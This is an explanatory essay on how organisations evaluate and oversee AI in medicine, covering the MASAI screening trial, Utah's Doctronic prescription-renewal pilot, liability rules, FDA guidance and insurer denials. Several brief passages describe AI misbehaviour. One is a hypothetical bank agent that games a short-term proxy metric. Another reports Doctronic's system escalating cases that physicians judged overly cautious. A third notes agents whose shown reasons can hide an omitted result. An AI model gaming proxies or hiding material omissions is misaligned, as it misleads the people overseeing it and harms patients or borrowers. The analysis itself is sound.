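| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags (not the *d*′ of signal detection theory), and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If people without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same scan result, the scan missed about 50 cancers rather than five, and its sensitivity is 57% and its specificity 91%.

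The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few biopsy results. It would be 63% if biopsies had found four missed cancers instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. The correction also fails if doctors chose whom to biopsy for reasons other than the scan, such as a lump. Still, ignoring the bias can be worse. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a heart scan whose sensitivity fell from 98% to 65% after correction, while its specificity rose from 13% to 67%.

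A clinic can make the same mistake when judging its reviewers. If it investigates only the prescriptions they flag, it will find few of the errors they missed, so their catch rate will look nearly perfect.

### The MASAI trial

Women with normal mammograms do not usually have biopsies, so screening programmes have to wait to find out about most missed cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' work without increasing the number of interval cancers.

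European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after reading the images without the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

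The radiologists could see the risk scores. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers regarded this as a "beneficial bias", because readers who know that cancer is more likely may overlook it less often. Signal detection theory also favours a lower threshold for reporting cancer when it is more likely.

The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers in January 2026.

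| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate. It passed narrowly, because the confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%.

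Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower by 11 cases, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The trial gives good evidence that interval cancers did not become much more common, but only weak evidence that they became rarer.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, followed. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, most of the gain. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced at the next screening or later, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Detections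 of cancers *in situ*, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose by 51%, compared with 24% for invasive cancers, although about half of the additional *in situ* cancers were high-grade. Later screening rounds could help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the first round found them early.

MASAI is nevertheless some of the best evidence that a programme can safely cut expert review. It randomised a large number of women and measured interval cancers, which are much closer to the outcome that matters than a count of detections. It does not support removing the radiologist, because at least one read every examination. All 16 radiologists worked at a single unit, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A newer version of the software, Transpara, gained clearance in the United States in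 December 2024, more than a year before the interval-cancer results appeared. Many Swedish regions had begun to use AI-supported screening by the time Lund University announced those results.

### Substitutes for waiting

Most organisations will not wait two years before they use a new agent, and if they did, the results would describe an outdated one. They can instead use a proxy, which is an early result that tends to go with the final outcome. Lång and colleagues used one in MASAI. After 80,033 women had enrolled, they checked whether AI-supported reading was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they considered safe. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and they concluded in 2023 that the method was safe enough for screening programmes to consider.

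The final results supported them, but the test was lenient. AI-supported reading could have found 40% fewer cancers than the control group and still passed. The proxy also predicted the direction of the outcome better than its size. If each extra cancer found at screening had meant one fewer interval cancer, the AI group would have had 17 interval cancers rather than 82.

Proxies are less trustworthy when an agent can improve them without improving the outcome. If a bank judges its agent by missed payments in the first six months, an agent that recommends a year of interest-only payments will do well, whatever happens when borrowers have to start repaying the principal. Short follow-up also makes proxies less trustworthy, even when nobody games them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of scans for early multiple sclerosis, in which studies with shorter follow-up tended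 to overstate sensitivity. Patients whose disease had not yet become apparent presumably counted as healthy, so the scans that missed them looked correct.

A second opinion is quicker than waiting for the outcome, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time, as is the expert whose answers are used to grade it. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and the agent looks less accurate than it is. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, and the agent looks perfect. High agreement may therefore reflect shared mistakes, especially if the expert saw the agent's answer first or the second opinion comes from a similar AI model. Even when two lawyers independently approve a clause, a court may read it differently.

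Testing a model on old cases with known outcomes avoids both the wait and the reliance on opinion, and an organisation can repeat the test whenever its model changes. Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, tested two versions of Transpara this way on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. If the test had included only the cancers found at screening, it would have shown the improvement but not the lack of progress on interval cancers. Many interval cancers may have been impossible to see at screening. Lång and colleagues cite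 earlier research in which only about 20% to 30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

Such a test can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and the women and the equipment may have changed since 2018. Old loan files also leave out the applicants whom the bank refused. A language model's training data may also cover a published case, including its result, so a law firm that tests an agent on decided cases should use judgments published after the training data ends. Few such judgments will exist for a newly released model, and the firm may replace the model before collecting enough.

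## Choosing which outputs an expert reviews

An organisation that can't wait years to learn the outcomes has to decide now which of its agent's outputs an expert will read. Experts can read every output, either before or after release. They can also read a random sample, or only the outputs that look risky or for which the AI reports low confidence.

### Reading everything

An expert has the chance to stop every error only if they review every output before release. If an agent makes errors in 2% of 10,000 prescription renewals and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 40 of the 200 faulty renewals still reach patients. The errors in these 40 are likely to be the hardest to see, such as a missing test result. Reviewing all 10,000 at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, and a patient who has run out of tablets has to wait for the reviewer.

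Reviewing every output after it has been used takes as long as reviewing it beforehand and can find the same errors, but by then the errors may have done harm. How much the review helps depends on how fast the harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it. If a patient receives a 90-day supply of a blood pressure drug at the wrong dose, a physician who notices on the third day can prevent most of the harm. She can't prevent an allergic reaction to the first tablet, and a bank can't easily take back a loan it has paid out.

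If reviewers fall behind when checking renewals before release, unread renewals pile up and patients complain. With review after release, patients still get their drugs, so a growing backlog may not concern anyone until something goes wrong.

### Sampling at random

Let *q* be the share of outputs with an error and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch in the work they read. If they read only a random share *s* of outputs before release, the rate of escaped errors is

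*q*(1 − *sd*)

With *q* = 2%, *s* = 10% and *d* = 80%, that is 2% × 0.92, or 1.84%. Of the 200 faulty renewals, about 20 fall in the sample and reviewers catch 16, so 184 reach patients. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 180 outside the sample. If reviewers read the sample after release, all 200 reach patients.

The sample is much more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. Finding 16 errors in 1,000 renewals gives a rate of 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.6%. If the clinic knows from planted errors that its reviewers catch 80%, it can correct the estimate to 2%. Because the sample is random, the estimate also applies to the 9,000 renewals that nobody read. The errors may also share a cause. If 12 of the 16 involve the same drug, the clinic can search its records for every renewal of that drug and correct many of the remaining errors.

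Reviewers who check small samples are slow to detect that an agent has got worse. Suppose a clinic issues 1,000 renewals a month and checks 100 of them, and a model update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 2%. Reviewers who catch 80% of serious errors would find exactly one in about 27% of months before the update and 32% of months after it. Finding one error in a month is therefore almost no evidence of whether the update made the agent worse.

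### Escalating by risk

Reviewers catch more errors if they read the outputs most likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 renewals are for riskier drugs and 11% of those are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 9,000, so there are still 200 errors in total. Reviewers who read the 1,000 riskier renewals catch 88 errors instead of 16. The MASAI trial used the same principle when it had a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk scores.

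The clinic then learns nothing about the remaining 9,000 renewals, which contain 90 errors. It could instead read 900 of the risky renewals and 100 chosen at random from the rest, which would catch about 80 errors instead of 88. That small loss is worth accepting for some information about the low-risk group. But there is a 45% chance that the 100 reviews would find no errors, so the clinic would need to combine several months of these reviews before drawing a conclusion.

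Fixed triggers can also account for risk by sending certain cases to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed several in a May memo about a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a drug that makes the body shed water and salt, the memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

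These triggers work regardless of the AI's confidence in its answer. But the questions depend on patients noticing and reporting their symptoms, and the triggers miss any danger that nobody thought to list.

### Escalating by the AI's confidence

In principle, the AI should defer to a person when

AI's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of review

If an error costs *L*, the AI errs with probability *p*ₐ, the expert errs with probability *p*ₑ and a review costs *r*, the rule becomes

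defer when *p*ₐ > *p*ₑ + *r*/*L*

If an error wastes 600 minutes, an expert errs 2% of the time and a review takes 15 minutes, the AI should defer when its chance of being wrong is above 4.5%. That threshold is the expert's 2% error rate plus the review time divided by the time an error wastes (15/600, or 2.5%). At a 5% chance of error, the AI's expected loss is 30 minutes, compared with 27 for the expert including the review, so it should defer, but at 4% its expected loss is only 24 minutes and it should not.

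The value of *p*ₑ has to be the error rate of the expert who will review the output. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a covering clinician working through a queue often approves refills with little individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. If such a clinician errs 6% of the time, sending her a case on which the AI has a 5% chance of error makes the decision slower and slightly more likely to be wrong.

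Nobody knows *p*ₐ for a particular case, which is a harder problem. The system has to use its own stated confidence, and that can be badly wrong for a group of cases even if it is right for most. In this invented example, 50 patients have poor kidney results that the AI never sees.

| Cases | Number | Error rate the AI states | True error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 | 1% | 1% | 8.5 |
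| Unseen kidney results | 50 | 1% | 40% | 20 |
| Visibly difficult | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20 |

With a threshold of 4.5%, the AI defers the 100 difficult cases, and the expert leaves about two errors in them. Another 28.5 errors go uncaught, 20 of them among the 50 patients whose kidney results the AI did not see. The expected loss on each of these patients is 240 minutes, far above the 27 minutes that a deferral takes. The AI keeps these cases because its stated loss for each is only six minutes.

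Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the AI can't distinguish the 50 cases from the 850 ordinary ones. An audit of all the confident cases would find that 3.2% were wrong, more than three times the stated rate, but that is still below 4.5%, so the rule would not justify sending them all to an expert. The clinic has to discover what the 50 cases have in common and write a trigger for it. Random sampling can help, since 100 confident cases chosen at random would include five or six of the 50 and about two of the AI's errors on them.

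### The rule of three

An organisation that wants to review less must first show that its agent's error rate is low enough. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen outputs all turn out clean is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Once that chance falls to 5%, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *q*. This takes about

*k* = 3/*q*

clean audits, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean audits, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

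Lijo applies the rule to his threshold error rate, below which checking takes more time than it saves. If an uncaught error wastes ten hours, the threshold is 0.85%, and a firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before it could stop checking. If it found one error, it would need to check about 560. If an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours, the threshold is 0.0083%, and the firm would need to check about 36,000 drafts without finding an error.

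These counts assume that auditors never miss an error. If they catch 80%, the firm needs 440 clean audits instead of 352. If they catch 16%, as junior clinicians did when looking for an AI's false statements, it needs 2,200. The counts also assume that the model and the kind of work it does stay the same. A firm that audits 20 drafts a week would take more than four months to reach 352, and its supplier may replace the model in that time.

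### Doctronic's review phases

In October 2025, Doctronic signed an agreement with Utah's AI office and Division of Professional Licensing to let its system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician, and the system must escalate complex cases and those with conflicting information.

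The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out phases that use most of the options above in turn. All parties had signed it, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
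| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) matches the signed agreement, but Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule so that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure drugs could have let the system issue blood thinners without prior review. The signed agreement counts patients, not prescriptions.

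Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two. That conflicts with the agreement, which requires physicians to review every decision in that phase and allows sampling only in phase three.

The agreement lists measures for each phase but no scores the system must reach. The measures for phase one are the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The share approved is a poor measure of safety because it rises when the system escalates fewer cases.

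### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. According to News From The States, the board argued that every renewal requires a new review of the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

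The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They offered the board, which is only advisory, a chance to review the data and future proposals.

The reply answers the call for immediate suspension better than it answers the board's medical argument, which applies most strongly to the phases without prior review. The state conceded part of that argument in its May memo, which describes what a pharmacy record leaves out compared with a full health record, including blood pressure trends, hospital discharge notes and serum creatinine. Serum creatinine is a blood test of kidney function that the memo calls relevant to metformin, one of the drugs Doctronic may renew.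 The memo also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term care, which the pilot provides.

Even so, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or take a free video appointment. It reasoned that many ordinary refills also happen without full records, that a requirement would shut out patients who have no regular doctor, and that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin on the list. The office also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but that review ends with phase one.

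### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the remaining escalations too cautious. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. For every 1,000 requests, the numbers are roughly as follows.

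| AI's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. The physicians may have been honest, but the product's expansion depended partly on their agreeing with it.

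The review process also biased the 97% figure in the AI's favour. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so an objection could be overturned, but a wrongly approved renewal still counted as a success. A fairer check would send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician who did not know the first one's verdict.

The physicians' objections were probably not purely random. If each physician had objected at random 9% of the time, the second would have backed only about 9% of the first one's objections. The published percentages imply that the second backed about a third, though the second physician may have known that a colleague had doubts.

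In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for cases where doctors reasonably differ, but it does not rule out errors that the AI and the reviewers share. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Some asked for missing laboratory results. If nobody asked, the reviewers could agree with the AI to renew a prescription without knowing that the patient's kidneys were failing.

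Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Tuning would save physicians' time, but it would also add cases to the group that will eventually go straight to pharmacies. The 91% agreement rate would no longer apply to that larger group, and the audits would have to start again.

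### What 250 reviewed cases can establish

If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no harmful errors, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful errors was below 1.2%. A rate just under that limit would mean about 120 harmful renewals in the next 10,000. The signed agreement counted patients rather than renewals. If each patient made one request and the AI escalated 28% of them, it would have recommended only 180 renewals, and the limit would rise to 1.7%.

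Imperfect reviewers weaken the result further. If they catch 80% of harmful errors, 250 clean reviews show only that the harmful error rate is below 1.5%, and if they catch 16%, only that it is below 7.4%. Doctronic's physicians may catch far more than 16%, but the state has not published any measure of how many errors they catch, such as results from a test with planted errors.

Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient, there is a 78% chance that 250 renewals would include no such case. Across the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, assuming one renewal each, the chance would still be 29%.

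However, 250 cases are enough to expose a plainly bad system. If 5% of renewals were harmful and reviewers caught 80% of them, the chance of finding no harmful renewals would be about 1 in 27,000. The sample also measures agreement fairly well, since a rate of 91% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 94%. It can therefore justify continuing the pilot, but not a claim that serious errors are rare enough to ignore.

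The state's change to 250 prescriptions per group helps. The formulary has at least nine drug classes, so if the groups match these classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. If none of those renewals contained a harmful error, the overall rate of such errors would be below about 0.13%. The upper limit for any one group would still be 1.2%, however, and safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that renewals of blood thinners are safe.

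Evidence from outside the pilot doesn't fill the gap. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Several of the study's authors, including a co-founder, were from the company. The study also looked at treatment decisions for new complaints, which is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the pre-launch evidence limited and criticised the lack of any plan at that time for independent evaluation.

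After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so it could not say whether patients were taking their medicines more reliably.

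### The pilot's status and its successors

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and a physician approved every renewal. The state had set up a working group with the licensing board. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the AI office must decide on any extension.

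Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

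For pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats patients, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes stricter stages. At first, two independent physicians must approve every AI-generated prescription. To move to retrospective review, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians must audit at least 10% of cases each month, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full human review.

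Doctronic would score 91% and miss the 95% pass mark if only the first physicians' verdicts counted, but would score 97% and pass if approval by either physician were enough. A pass mark therefore means little until the state also specifies who reviews the cases and how to count disagreements between reviewers.

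## How clinicians answer for AI work

If a physician signs a prescription renewal prepared by an AI agent and the drug harms the patient, the patient can sue the physician and the state medical board can discipline her. Her hospital and the company that built the agent may also have to pay. How much of the blame each party bears depends on rules that mostly predate AI.

### Negligence and the standard of care

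A malpractice suit is usually a claim of negligence. The patient must prove that the physician owed the patient a duty, that the physician's treatment fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the patient's injury. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. An error by the AI does not automatically mean that the physician breached this standard, and she cannot defend herself simply by showing that the AI agreed with her.

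In a 2019 article in JAMA, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for a physician who receives AI advice. The table gives a simplified version of their analysis for cases in which the patient is harmed.

| AI's advice | What the physician does | Risk of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows the advice | Low |
| Standard care | Does something else | High |
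| Unusual care | Follows the advice | High |
| Unusual care | Gives standard care instead | Low |

A physician's liability risk depends on whether she gave standard care, whatever the AI advised. She is therefore legally safest if she uses AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, but her patients then lose the benefit of any unusual suggestion that is correct. This could change if competent physicians generally came to rely on AI, because the standard of care follows their practice.

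In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician's decision in an invented case. Participants found the decision more reasonable if she accepted an AI's advice to give standard care, but she got no similar protection if she rejected its advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead. A physician who expects jurors to judge her the same way has more reason to defer to the AI.

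The patient may also struggle to prove causation. The prescriber who renewed metformin at full dose, without asking why the patient's kidney function had fallen, probably breached the standard of care. The patient would still have to show that a proper review would have prevented her injury.

### What medical boards expect

A medical board can discipline a physician even if nobody was harmed. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which states that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and "should be held ...". Taken literally, that is stricter than negligence law, because the physician would answer even for harm that no competent colleague could have prevented. The rest of the policy is milder. It recommends that boards hold physicians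 more closely to account as a tool's function comes closer to practising medicine, so a diagnostic system calls for more scrutiny than one that books appointments.

Under the policy, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation must be able to give a reason for the treatment. She may fall below the standard of care if she can't, even if the patient does well. If she rejects the recommendation, she should record why. She must also check any medical records that the AI writes for her. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes became common.

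The FSMB does not want to ban "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. It expects the physician to explain why following or ignoring the output met the standard of care. This is reasonable, since she can justify a dose of metformin from the label and the patient's results without knowing anything about the model. But the FSMB also expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output. For a language model, she could offer little more than a guess or the model's own unreliable explanation.

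State boards can discipline clinicians, though the FSMB can't, and some have adopted rules similar to its own. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) lists penalties for misusing AI, from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence, and leaves the board to judge each case.

The FSMB still listed the 2024 policy after its May 2026 meeting, but is revising it. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) describes a group that will reassess the policy and draft guidelines for state boards, focusing particularly on AI that works with little or no physician supervision. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported on 8 December that the FSMB was pushing for physician-level standards for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions. The recommendations have no force until state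 boards adopt them.

This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2024, when the FSMB took it as settled that boards regulate physicians, not tools. Even then, it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they could oversee whoever provides care, "human or otherwise". Boards that want to set standards for software may need their legislatures to authorize them.

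The American Medical Association (AMA) has also proposed a liability framework that calls for clear accountability. Under a separate AMA framework, AI agents would earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*.

### The hospital's and the developer's share

The 2024 policy holds the doctor responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplies the AI (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*). A court, however, can hold others responsible too. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. A hospital may also be negligent itself, for example if it bought a tool without checking how well it worked, or kept using it after physicians reported errors.

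The developer is harder to hold liable. A patient can argue that the software was defective or lacked proper warnings, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician, who is supposed to pass the warning on. If courts apply that rule to AI, a developer that tells physicians to check every output will have a good defence, even if it knows that physicians seldom check.

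Contracts can shift more of the liability away from AI vendors. In July 2026, 11 organisations wrote to the FSMB to oppose AI prescription renewals until regulators had reviewed them. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), cites concerns that some AI vendors reserve broad contractual protections while patients struggle to get the records they need to find out who was at fault. In its 2024 policy, the FSMB asks hospitals to give physicians training and performance reports for each tool, and developers to build tools that boards can audit, but medical boards have no general authority over hospitals or developers.

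### The FDA's independent-review test

In US law, whether a clinician can check an AI's advice helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

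1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language whom the software is for, what information it uses, how it works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician would not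 have time to review the basis for its output, and time pressure worsens automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA gives examples of how much a developer must disclose. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies passes, because the oncologist gets the full study reports and can see which studies best match her patient. A similar program for depression fails because it provides neither. A third program suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It also fails, because the physician can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most.

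Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. If the software passes, the clinician's review replaces the agency's. The weakness is that the test depends on what the developer intends and discloses, not on how many errors clinicians catch. A program could meet all four criteria even if its users missed most of its mistakes, as did the junior clinicians who caught only 16% of an AI's false statements. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to run usability tests.

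### When nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning

The FDA asks for the basis of a recommendation rather than a record of the computation, and it accepts a summary of the general approach, including for AI. An agent therefore does not fail this requirement just because nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a recommendation.

Suppose an agent recommends renewing metformin and shows the patient's last two kidney results, the relevant passage of the drug's label and a note that it found no information about upcoming scans. The prescriber can compare the recommendation with the evidence even though she doesn't know how the model produced it. A second agent recommends the full dose because a model trained on millions of records predicts that patients like this one do well on it. She can't check that prediction herself. Unless its developer disclosed much more, the second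 agent would probably fail for the same reasons as the mammogram program.

The first agent may still mislead her. The reasons it displays may have had nothing to do with its recommendation, though this matters little if they are sound, since they still support the dose. An omission matters more, because a list of reasons can look complete without the one result that should have stopped the renewal. The FDA expects software not to omit material information, but a clinician who sees only the agent's summary, and no log of the records it opened, can't tell whether anything is missing.

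An agent that sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself fails the third criterion because it replaces the professional's judgement. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. This policy covers an agent that proposes a renewal for a prescriber to review, but not one that sends the renewal without review.

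### Insurers' claim denials

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether care is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna was using a system called PXDX to check the tests and procedures on each claim against those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

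That comes to about 100 hours of work. At two minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 31 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna replied that PXDX was not AI and that no patient went without care, since the review took place after treatment. But patients could still receive the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the system to proceed.

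A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used it to cut off payment for older patients' care, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were wrong. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for all denials. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

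Regulators and legislatures have since tried to make sure that a clinician decides.

| Where | In force from | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people) | 2024 | A professional with relevant expertise must review the denial |
| California | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care; a licensed clinician must decide |
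| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Arizona | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |

California already required a licensed clinician to make these denials before it passed its AI law, and a doctor had signed every one of Cigna's. Another rule requiring a clinician to decide will therefore achieve little if a signature satisfies it. Arizona's law is more promising because it requires individual review, which rules out signing in batches, but it sets no minimum review time and would be hard to enforce without records of what the medical director opened. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most Americans insured through work are in such plans.

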